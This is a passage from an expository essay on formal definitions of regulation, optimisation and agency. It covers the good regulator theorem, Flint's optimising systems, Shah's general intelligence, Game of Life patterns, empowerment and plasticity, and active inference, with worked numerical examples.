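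Entropy also does not depend on which outcomes are good. A hut certain to be at 0 °C all night has zero entropy, but it also scores zero bits of optimisation. A hut equally likely to be at 18 or 21 °C has 1 bit of entropy, but it averages 2.5 bits of optimisation by the ranking and default used earlier. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, although they consider the ability to limit it a prerequisite. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg extended the analysis to a more general class of cost functions, which can reflect a controller's purpose.

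### Does a good regulator need a model?

The bound limits how much a regulator can achieve with a given amount of information, but it doesn't specify the regulator's internal structure. Conant and Ashby claimed in their title that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. They thought neuroscientists could learn from this what to look for, because a brain that keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently would have to build models of its environment.

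In their theorem, the regulator's response and the state of the rest of the system together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome's entropy as low as possible. They prove that the *simplest* optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

The proof starts from the assumption that an optimal regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response that leads to the more likely outcome would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and so lower their entropy. But an optimal regulator already minimises this entropy, so the assumption must be false. All the responses it gives to a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could use just one of them. The simpler regulator's responses are a function of the system's state, and this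 function is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. It allows optimal regulators that aren't models, though Conant and Ashby call these unnecessarily complex. It also doesn't show that a regulator predicts anything. In the hut, "on in bitter or cold weather, otherwise off" counts as a model of the weather. So does "always go to the cellar", though it gives the same answer for every state and few people would call it a model.

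Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021, in which the regulator has to compress what it observes into a memory before it finds out which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal performance has to preserve the probabilities of the system's possible states. Such a memory is a much better candidate for a model, and the regulator needs it because it doesn't know in advance which facts will matter.

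In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the agent and its environment stay within a set of good states for ever. For example, a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, and that these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive.

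Their theorem covers every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. However, the beliefs are part of an interpretation that an observer chooses, and they may be trivial. The person in the cellar could "believe" throughout that the weather might be anything. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why simple robots can perform tasks without any obvious internal model. Allowing trivial beliefs makes the theorem more general, but also means that having a model in this sense is not evidence of intelligence.

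### Agents with many goals

A stronger result needs a stronger assumption about what the agent can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and must choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps.

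They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe its state fully, and that its rules never change. The agent must have at least two actions and must be able to get from any state to any other. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, somebody who knows only the agent's policy can estimate *P* with an error of at most

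√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

When an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. For rare events, the bound is weaker relative to their probability, so an agent can do well without estimating that probability accurately.

The method is to offer the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and the agent must choose between making it open on at most 30 of the next 100 pushes and making it open on more than 30. A competent agent will pursue the likelier result. Changing the threshold until the agent switches goals shows roughly how many openings per 100 pushes its policy implies.

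The goals must involve more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for goals that concern only the next moment need not reveal anything definite about these probabilities. An agent with such goals only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals. This is encouraging, although an environment with 20 fully visible states is very easy.

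Richens and colleagues show that the policy contains a world model in the sense that the information is present in it. They say that this doesn't prove the agent uses the information to plan. The proof applies however the agent works inside, so a giant table of stored answers would also contain a world model if it met the same standard. For the same reason, the result can't show whether the agent learned the model or its builder supplied it. It does show that steering well towards many distant goals requires a great deal of information about the world.

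### The thermostat and the other cases

In the valley with a thousand patches, the ball removes about 10 bits of entropy without sensing anything. This whole reduction belongs to ΔH_open, so the ball performs like a thick wall. The random walker resembles the roulette wheel, and uncertainty about the walker's position grows with each step.

The bacterium resembles Rosenblueth and colleagues' amoeba. Signals from the sugar correct its course, but it doesn't predict where a moving source will go. Like the homeostat, natural selection tries random changes and keeps some of them, but it has no setting to compare the results with, so it doesn't obviously count as regulation by feedback.

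The chess program predicts far better, since it calculates many moves ahead, and it needs a huge variety of replies to cope with its opponent's moves. It has only one goal, though, so its success at chess isn't enough for Richens and colleagues' theorem to apply. The human engineer pursues many goals that each take many steps. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to her either, because she can't observe the whole state of her world, but it would be surprising if she could build bridges without knowing a lot about how steel behaves.

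The thermostat fits this definition better than any earlier one. It has a final condition, responds to its own errors, and keeps working when the weather changes unpredictably. If its sensor reports only "too cold" or "warm enough", each reading supplies at most 1 bit, so each action can remove at most 1 bit more entropy than the best blind action.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold and leave it on as the room got colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with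 its design process as an agent.

A thermostat with a homeostat's switches might pass their test by itself. As the room grew colder, the switches would keep changing the wiring until the temperature stayed within its limits. The thermostat would then have a new policy suited to the new heater, but it would have found that policy by blind trial, and somebody else would still have chosen the limits.

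## Optimisation as robust convergence

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test on its own but passes when considered together with its designers, so the result depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition that avoids this problem. His essay *The Ground of Optimization* considers the whole system, such as the house, heater, thermostat and air together, and the states it tends towards.

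### The parts of the definition

A system's *configuration space* is the set of all arrangements it could be in. Flint calls the system an *optimising system* if it tends to reach a small part of this space, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger part, the *basin of attraction*, and still does so after *perturbations*, which are changes made along the way.

His first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly changes it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. The slope of this expression is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a fixed fraction of the slope, say a twentieth, from *x*. From 1, the estimates go to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.2 and the estimates approach 1.414 again. Most programs would crash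 or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a variable they were using.

Flint says the first estimate can be any number, which isn't quite right. The slope at 0 is zero, so an estimate of 0 never changes. From −1 the program finds −√2, and from 10 it jumps to −186 and then moves further away with each step. But these exceptions fit his more general point that every basin of attraction has a boundary.

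A building site has a much larger basin. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If somebody knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. The target set is every arrangement in which the materials form the house in the blueprint. The basin is every arrangement in which the builders can work and the materials are usable. Scrambling the atoms thoroughly enough would take the system out of its basin, which Flint describes as the system's death.

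Flint also gives examples of systems that don't meet his definition. Moving one billiard ball while the balls are bouncing around a table changes where they come to rest. A push moves a satellite into a new orbit, and it doesn't return to the old one. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it keeps water in a tiny part of the space the water could occupy. Flint excludes the capped bottle because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water stays in the bottle, but a molecule placed outside would not go back in.

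Optimisation power measures how improbable a result was by default. Flint instead asks whether the system would still have reached that result if something had gone wrong.

### Robustness and retargeting

A ball in a valley is an optimising system by this definition, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if somebody pushes it on the way. Flint accepts this but treats optimisation as a matter of degree. *Robustness* depends on how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand, and how large. The ball can recover from a change in its position or speed, but not from a new barrier across the slope. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier.

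The robot also adds weaknesses. One wrong bit in its memory might disable it, whereas few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling. Another wrong bit might reverse its goal, so that it carries the ball to the top of the hill just as reliably. Flint uses *retargetability* to mean the extent to which a tiny change can give a system a new target without making it less robust. The ball alone has almost none. A tree has a little, but somebody would have to change the DNA in all its cells to give it leaves of a different shape.

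### Keeping the engine and the object together

When a robot moves a vase in a room, it is easy to say which part does the optimising and which part it acts on, but this isn't easy to say of a tree. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may grow a new trunk if somebody cuts it down. Natural selection explains how such a seed came to exist, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow. The DNA can't do anything without the cells around it, and changing it in a few cells would hardly affect the tree's growth.

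Filan had also asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, which needn't have a part that does the optimising. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan answered that the liver clearly is an optimiser, but of things like stable conditions in the body, not income. Filan's answer seems better, and perturbations can support it. If the person stops working, the liver keeps regulating the blood but does nothing to restore the income.

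Flint's approach is more useful where the boundary between agent and environment is unclear. When an engineer keeps notes or trains herself out of a bad habit, she is both the agent and part of what she changes. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, whose work influenced Flint, had described many difficulties with theories that separate an agent from its environment when the agent has to reason about itself. With Flint's approach, an observer can ask where the engineer and her surroundings are heading without deciding whether her notes are part of her mind.

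This definition doesn't distinguish active from passive intelligence, because changes to oneself and changes to one's surroundings both happen inside the system. The fox with its coat and the person with their stove are each part of a system that tends towards a state in which they are warm. The definition can only compare how much disruption each system survives.

### Shah's definition of general intelligence

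Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used Flint's concepts to define general intelligence in a comment on the essay. He defines a task as an environment with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimising system for that target set. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target set and how robust the system is. The generality of the object's intelligence depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it performs on them.

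Shah counts only "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, but not tasks such as putting the molecules of the air into one particular arrangement. He doesn't define "interesting", yet he uses it in place of the weights with which Legg and Hutter set how much each task counts.

Shah noticed that the definition is too broad. An accounting program and a human accountant together tend towards correct accounts, so the program seems to solve the task. A liver also qualifies, because adding one to a person who lacks it restores a system that makes money. Shah suggested requiring the system to withstand any change in the behaviour of the people in it. This would exclude both the program and the liver, since neither achieves the result if the person stops trying.

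Flint pointed out that the object also needs information about the target. A robot that can put a vase at any given coordinates is, strictly speaking, a slightly different object each time somebody enters new ones. Flint proposed assessing the rule that turns goals into objects, while Shah preferred to include a specification in the task. Shah's version would help to separate ability from willingness. Shah wrote that he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't, so his behaviour alone doesn't show that he is able to. He thought the framework was weaker for leaving out motivation and trying.

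### How small is the target?

The universe tends towards disorder from almost any starting point. Flint says it is at most an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are already disordered, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. Death raises the same problem, since a tree's atoms can form far more dead arrangements than living ones.

But the size of a set depends on what one counts. A commenter gave the example of a metal bar that is hot at one end, where the heat spreads until the temperature is uniform. The bar is an optimising system if we count temperature patterns, because a uniform temperature is only one of a huge number of possible patterns. But if we count arrangements of atoms, the target is not small, because the final temperature allows more arrangements than the starting pattern did.

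Counting atoms would also exclude cases that Flint wants to include. Another commenter observed that entropy rises in any closed system, even a sealed box of soil in which a mushroom grows. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source, or judging the system only up to a certain time. Either approach answers the objection that everything eventually decays, but an observer still has to choose a coarser description, such as one that tracks the ball's position and ignores the atoms it warms by friction.

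The choice of description affects the score. A program that keeps setting an 8-bit variable to 0 reduces 256 possible values to one. With a 64-bit variable, it reduces about 18 billion billion values to one, though the job is no harder. The commenter who raised this problem suggested using the simplest adequate description, but doubted that observers would always agree on it.

The observer can't be free to choose the basin either. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory imagined a bottle cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would end up in the bottle. But if an observer defines the basin as the arrangements with all the water already inside, as Flint did for the ordinary cap, this bottle also fails to count as an optimising system. Defining the basin as every starting point from which the system reaches the target fixes this.

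Some goals don't fit a target set. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible never arrives at a final state, because there is always a higher speed. An AI that tries only to keep a chess set in its present position, and stops trying once somebody disturbs it, has a target set as large as its basin. Several commenters therefore recommended replacing the target set with a utility function. Flint worried that every system would then count as optimising, since we can always find some function that rises as the system changes.

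The most serious omission from Flint's definition may be a program that finds a minimum by solving an equation directly. It starts outside the target set, with no answer in memory, and ends inside it. But it never has a rough estimate to improve, and overwriting an intermediate result will usually make the answer wrong. The definition favours systems that keep correcting themselves, as in negative feedback, over those that get things right first time.

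### The Game of Life

Vika Krakovna and Ramana Kumar made Flint's concepts more precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. John Conway's Game of Life runs on an infinite grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules don't distinguish an agent from its environment.

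| Pattern | What it does | Flint's counterpart | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stays as it is | Bottle cap | No |
| Glider | Travels across the grid, and doesn't return to its path after a disturbance | Satellite | No |
| Eater | Destroys gliders that run into it | Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Seeks out other patterns and destroys them | Ball with a robot | Yes |

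They call whatever surrounds a pattern its *context*. A pattern is robust for a set of target boards and a set of contexts if the game reaches one of the targets whenever the pattern starts in one of those contexts. For the eater, the contexts might be boards with gliders heading towards it, and the only target might be a board containing just the eater. The basin of attraction is the largest such set of contexts, so the observer doesn't choose it.

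Perturbations are part of the starting board. To disturb a pattern after 100 steps, one places a glider on the starting board so that it reaches the pattern then. Kumar and Krakovna think some outside interventions probably can't be represented this way.

They leave the size of a set undefined, although they consider counting boards, counting live cells and using Kolmogorov complexity. The definition needs some such measure, because without one any pattern is perfectly robust for the target "every board that starts with this pattern on it", which it reaches before the first step.

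They first included death as an optimising system, with the empty board as its target. The target isn't too large, since it is a single board, and stray cells with too few neighbours do die out. They withdrew the example because stray cells also die out in the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would qualify. A commenter was less troubled by this and compared it to two planets 20 light years away that are about to collide. The universe is heading for that collision whatever people on Earth do, so it makes sense to treat the planets and the Earth as independent systems. Shah's test gives a similar answer for the stray cells, because they would die without the pattern and so adding it achieves nothing.

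The Game of Life also suggests a conflict between robustness and retargetability. Rotating a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, sends the gliders to a different quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer makes it calculate something else. But a passing glider could also change that input, so the feature that makes the pattern easy to redirect also makes it easier to disrupt.

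### Moving up an ordering

Alex Altair, who also works on the theory of agents, keeps the whole-system view but replaces the target set with an ordering. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, he defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up this ordering over time. This definition can cover the traveller who always wants to go faster.

Altair scores each state in bits, using the same formula as optimisation power, and subtracts the starting score from the final one. Suppose three coins start with one head, and states with more heads rank higher. By default, the chance of at least one head is 7/8, so the starting state scores 0.19 bits. The chance of three heads is 1/8, so that state scores 3 bits. A process that turns the two tails into heads has therefore done 2.81 bits of optimisation. A process that turns heads into tails has done a negative amount.

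The ordering doesn't have to be anybody's preference, and Altair stresses that it is not a utility function. He treats agents as a narrower class of optimisers that form beliefs, model the effects of their actions and choose according to a reward or an explicit objective. When a reader suggested a solar flare would count as optimisation, Altair agreed it probably would, like a ball rolling into a basin. He thinks the really dangerous AI systems will be agents, but that researchers should understand the wider class first.

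Any process moves up an ordering that puts its final state at the top, so Altair still has to answer Flint's worry. *Draft: Detecting optimization* compares the problem to seeing a coin land heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin gives that sequence about once in a million tries, the same as any other sequence of 20, but a coin that always lands heads is a simple alternative explanation. If one coin in 10,000 always landed heads, then after 20 heads the coin would be about 100 times likelier to be one of those than a fair one. A jumbled sequence has no comparable alternative explanation, because a coin made to produce exactly that sequence is far less likely to exist. Altair proposes using Kolmogorov complexity to decide which final states are simple enough to need an explanation.

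This reply answers the objection about arbitrary targets, but not the one about the ball, because the ball's target is very simple. Altair's research group, Dovetail, accepts that result. *Defining optimization* counts systems that settle into a basin as boring optimisers, and agents as more interesting ones. Dovetail calls anything that moves up an ordering an "optimising system". Its page of terms, *Optimization*, reserves "optimiser" for a particular region that is responsible for the movement, if there is one. *Order-theoretic optimization* adds that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is going up, but usually not which of two systems is optimising more strongly.

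*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) illustrates this with two agents and four ranked states. One agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise. The other reaches the second-best 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time. The ordering alone doesn't determine which agent did better. Altair's measure in bits does, but the result depends on the states' default probabilities, much as it would depend on a utility function if one were used. If all four states are equally likely by default, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the default probabilities are 40%, 5%, 45% and 10%, from best to worst, the first agent averages 0.74 bits and the second 1.14.

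### What convergence leaves out

A critical review of Flint's essay argued that agency requires learning as well as optimisation. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. If convergence alone were enough, a theory of dangerous optimisers would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from AI.

The review is right that something is missing, and Shah's generality supplies part of it, because an object that solves many varied tasks must act differently in different surroundings. But the giant table of stored answers could pass Shah's test without learning, so anyone who agrees with Wang or Chollet would have to require learning separately. Another commenter wanted to define optimisation by the computation inside a system, such as planning towards a goal, instead of by its results. That would exclude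 the ball, but it would also give up the main attraction of Flint's approach, that an observer can apply it without knowing how the system works.

### Where the seven systems fall

The ball is a weak optimising system. Its intelligence by Shah's definition is close to zero, because it would achieve very little in any environment other than a slope.

The random walker shows why the system has to stay in the target set. In a closed room, the walker will eventually reach any given spot, wherever it starts and however often somebody moves it, but it then wanders off again. Krakovna and Kumar distinguish reaching a target from staying there for good, and the walker only reaches it.

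A heated house with a thermostat easily qualifies as an optimising system, and turning the dial gives it a new target. One commenter noted that tampering with the temperature sensor would also change the target, while interfering with the heater would be more likely to break the system. The bacterium and its dish also qualify, though less reliably, because the bacterium tends to end up near the sugar even if somebody moves it.

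Natural selection is harder to assess because it has no obvious target. A commenter on Flint's essay suggested that the target is any arrangement in which the numbers and kinds of living things are roughly stable. There are many such arrangements, so on this view selection happened to settle in one where intelligence occurred, rather than aiming at intelligence. Altair counts evolution as optimisation even though it has no target written down anywhere.

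Together, the chess program, its opponent and the board tend towards positions in which the program has won. A strong program may still beat a weak player after losing its queen. This makes it very robust, but only at one task.

The engineer and her building site can recover from bad weather, late deliveries and mistakes in the plans, and she could do as well at many other tasks. She therefore ranks highest on Shah's definition. Flint would not try to divide the credit for the bridge between her, her tools and her teachers. Shah's test at least lets us compare how the site would develop with and without her.

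## Influencing and being influenced

Flint's definition treats an agent and its surroundings as one system, so it doesn't measure how much either affects the other. Other researchers treat the two separately and measure the influence in each direction. A system is then active insofar as its actions affect what it later observes, and passive insofar as its observations affect what it later does, and most living things are both.

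### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a quantity that almost any creature would benefit from having. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status in its group, and a person with more money in the bank. They suggested that sugar, status and money all bring more options. Othello players had similarly found that it usually helps to have more moves available than one's opponent.

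Counting actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat a series of actions as a message, and what the agent senses afterwards as the message received:

empowerment = max I(A; S).

A is the series of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I is their mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a communication channel.

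Suppose an animal on a grid can step north, south, east or west, and can tell which cell it is in. If it takes each step a quarter of the time, its final position gives 2 bits (log₂ 4) of information about which step it took. No other probabilities give more, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a cell with walls on all four sides, every step leaves the animal where it was, so its empowerment is 0. With walls on two sides, its empowerment is 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), because a blocked step leaves it in place and there are three possible results. Its empowerment would also be 0 on ice so slippery that it slid in a random direction whichever way it stepped, even though it would move a great deal.

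Empowerment depends on what the animal can sense as well as where it can move. If all the cells looked alike, its empowerment would be 0 even in the open. Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent that could stay where it was or step to a neighbouring cell. It could reach 41 cells in four steps, but they limited its sensor to 20 possible readings, so its empowerment couldn't exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. An evolutionary search found sensors that reached this limit near a signal source at the centre of the grid. At the most distant place they tested, the best sensor gave only 2.81 bits.

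An agent can also raise its empowerment score by tampering with its senses. Someone who holds a candle under a thermometer controls the reading without heating the room. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) suggests counting influence that passes through a change in the world separately. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that for continuous quantities, such as temperature, empowerment also depends on the resolution of the measurement and can be infinite in an idealised system without noise.

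The maximum in the formula describes what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does. An animal that smells a dog to the north won't step north a quarter of the time, as the maximising policy would, but it still has 2 bits of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) therefore treats the maximising policy as a way to score a situation, not as a prediction of anyone's behaviour.

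### The same measure in reverse

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) add the environment's influence on the agent. They assume that an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals, but assume nothing about goals, rewards or what goes on inside the agent. Each side has a finite set of at least two signals, and the history so far determines the probability of each possible next signal.

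Ordinary mutual information can't separate the two directions, because it is the same whichever side influenced the other. Abel and colleagues instead build on *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

At each step *i*, this measures how many bits of information the agent's actions so far give about the new observation, beyond what earlier observations gave. The reverse quantity measures how much earlier observations reveal about each new action, beyond what earlier actions revealed. The two quantities add up to the ordinary mutual information between actions and observations. Abel and colleagues extend the definition to any two stretches of time, so it can measure, for example, how much Monday's observations influenced Thursday's actions.

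They define *plasticity* as the directed information from observations to actions, maximised over the set of environments under consideration, and *empowerment* as the directed information from actions to observations, maximised over a set of agents. If each set has only one member, these quantities measure the influence that actually occurs, called *realised* plasticity and empowerment.

For example, suppose a traveller and a neighbour in the next hut signal to each other with lamps. Every minute for ten minutes, the traveller sets their lamp to on or off, and then the neighbour sets theirs. If the traveller decides by tossing a coin and the neighbour copies the signal, the traveller has 10 bits of realised empowerment and 0 bits of plasticity. If the neighbour tosses the coin and the traveller copies the neighbour's previous signal, the traveller has 0 bits of empowerment and 9 bits of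 plasticity, because there was nothing to copy in the first minute.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity always equals its environment's empowerment, and the reverse. In their example of a poker game between Alice and Bob, having more chips lets Alice make more kinds of bet, which gives her more empowerment and gives Bob more to respond to. The proof is very short because the definitions treat agent and environment alike, so swapping the two changes only the names. It follows that an agent, however capable, has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions, and no plasticity in one that never gives it new information.

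An observation counts as "news" only if the agent's own actions did not already settle it. In a deterministic environment, those actions settle everything the agent will observe, so its plasticity is zero. This seems wrong for the traveller who finds the warm setting after somebody rewires the hut's switches, because the traveller clearly learned something. The definition gives the traveller nonzero plasticity only if the wiring is treated as random, so that each temperature reveals something that was not already fixed.

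### A limit on the total

In the lamp example, the traveller's realised empowerment and plasticity can't add up to more than 10 bits. Their sum is the mutual information between the two series of signals, and ten on-or-off signals can't carry more than 10 bits about anything. In general, for *k* actions and *l* observations over the same two stretches of time,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of *k* log₂ |A| and *l* log₂ |O|,

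where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The published version counts one step too few in each stretch, so it would wrongly give a limit of zero for a single exchange, but the proof works once the count is corrected.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse has no control over the light in the first room and full control in the last. In a simplified version with five rooms, the mouse chooses "on" or "off" at each step. This choice sets the light with the probability in the table, and otherwise a coin toss sets it.

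| Room | Chance that the light obeys | Greatest empowerment, bits per step | Greatest plasticity, bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The light in the last room gives the mouse no new information, because it shows only what the mouse has just chosen. Every flash in the first room gives the mouse new information, but the mouse can do nothing about the flashes.

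Abel and colleagues prove a limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment, but they overstate it when they write that plasticity strictly determines how much empowerment an agent can achieve. The theorem doesn't require any agent to be near the limit. A prisoner in a dark, silent cell has almost no plasticity or empowerment, and opening the door increases both. An agent can also get around the limit by alternating between the two, as an engineer does when she surveys the ground in spring and builds in summer.

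### Does having both make an agent?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This excludes a machine that always does the same thing and one that responds to every input but has no effect.

The proposal works poorly for predictable systems. A deterministic environment gives an agent no plasticity, so, by the mirror result, a deterministic agent has no realised empowerment. Its observations already determine its next action, so the action adds no information about what follows. A chess program that always gives the same reply in the same position would therefore not count as an agent, however well it played, but it would count as one if it sometimes chose at random between equally good moves.

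Taking the maximum over every possible agent avoids this, but the figure then depends only on the pieces, the board and the opponent, so it is the same for a champion and a beginner in the same position. Neither version measures skill, because the realised measure increases with unpredictability and the potential measure increases with opportunity.

Plasticity has a similar limitation. It counts any effect of observations on actions, including copying a neighbour's lamp, whereas Chollet's measure counts only experience that leads to skill. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures the effect on an agent's policy or memory instead of its actions. That would come closer to measuring learning, though a policy can also change for the worse.

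### The gliding bird and the diver

Philosophers have tried to distinguish acting from being acted on without measuring information in bits. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to define its own boundary with its surroundings, to be the active source of what it does, and to act according to its own norms. They call the second condition *interactional asymmetry*.

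*How to Define the Power of Intelligence* first considers defining activity by energy, but that would make a gliding bird passive, as Rosenblueth and colleagues held, even though it steers where it wants with small wing movements. Statistical influence isn't a sufficient definition either. A person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it follow nearly the same path, and gravity dominates both. Without a large sample of almost identical falls, it would be hard to distinguish the two statistically.

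This objection is much stronger against realised influence than against potential influence. A moment before the dive, the diver could have stepped back, while the person who slipped could not. An observer who knew what options each had would see the difference, though a recording of the two falls wouldn't show it.

Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent *modulates* its interaction with its surroundings. They write

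dS/dt = F_Q(S, E), dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), Δp = H_T(S).

In the first two equations, which are symmetrical, the agent's state S and the environment's state E each affect how the other changes, under a set of conditions Q. In the third, the agent's state changes some of those conditions, *p*, over a period T. For example, the diver standing on the cliff is in contact with solid ground. A few muscle movements replace that condition with free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

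They then try all three conditions on five cases:

| Case | Its own boundary? | Active source? | Its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell with water passing through its membrane by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
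| Bacterium using its metabolism to swim towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tremors come from the person's own body and affect the surroundings, but the person isn't trying to do anything with them. The kitten gets exactly the warmth it needs, but the mother provides it. Asymmetry alone would also admit a geyser, which builds up pressure and repeatedly changes its own relation to the air and ground. Excluding the geyser requires the condition about norms.

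For Barandiaran and colleagues, the most basic norm comes from the fragility of living things. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself, so some events are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. A planet has no such norm because it can't fail to follow its orbit. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, keeps this idea and traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. This account gives a standard of success that empowerment lacks, but self-maintenance is a narrow standard for human actions such as working all night on somebody else's bridge.

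### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed a theory that describes perception and action as two ways to reduce surprise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the mathematics. An agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it holds a belief *q*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After an observation *x*, it adjusts its belief to reduce the *variational free energy*:

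F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ ideal belief) − log₂ p(x).

The ideal belief is the one that follows from probability theory after seeing *x*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far *q* is from this ideal belief and is zero if they match. The last part, the surprise, is larger the less probable the observation was beforehand.

Suppose a traveller thinks it equally likely that a stove in the next room is lit or out. Warm air comes under the door, which happens 90% of the time if the stove is lit and 10% if it is out. The surprise is 1 bit. If the traveller's belief that the stove is lit stays at 50%, the free energy is 1.74 bits. If it moves to 90%, the free energy falls to 1 bit, its minimum.

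To choose an action, the agent also needs a *goal distribution*, which gives high probabilities to the observations it wants. Suppose the traveller's goal distribution gives 99% to a warm room and 1% to a cold one. Relative to this goal, a cold room has a surprise of 6.64 bits and a warm one has 0.01. Suppose also that the room will be warm 90% of the time if the traveller lights the stove and 10% of the time if he does nothing. The expected surprise is then 0.68 bits for lighting the stove and 5.98 bits for doing nothing, so the traveller should light it.

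The full score for a plan, the *expected free energy*, also subtracts the information that the agent expects to gain about the world. In the example, this expected gain is zero if the traveller already knows what state the stove will be in. Levine therefore uses two related formulas, although people often describe active inference as reducing one quantity in two ways. The first formula compares observations with what the agent predicts, and the second with what it wants.

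This division also differs from the one between the fox and the person with the stove. Here only a change of mind counts as passive, because believing that the room is cold doesn't make anyone warmer. A thicker coat does change what the fox feels, so growing one counts as active, like lighting the stove.

An old objection is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would stay in a dark, quiet room forever. One standard answer is the goal distribution, because a creature that "expects" to be fed will find the dark room more and more surprising. The other is the value of information, which gives the creature a reason to look outside.

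These answers make it harder for the theory to avoid Flint's separate objection that a utility function can be found to fit any system, even the ball in the valley. Levine points out that any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten as a goal distribution, so the objection applies to goal distributions too.

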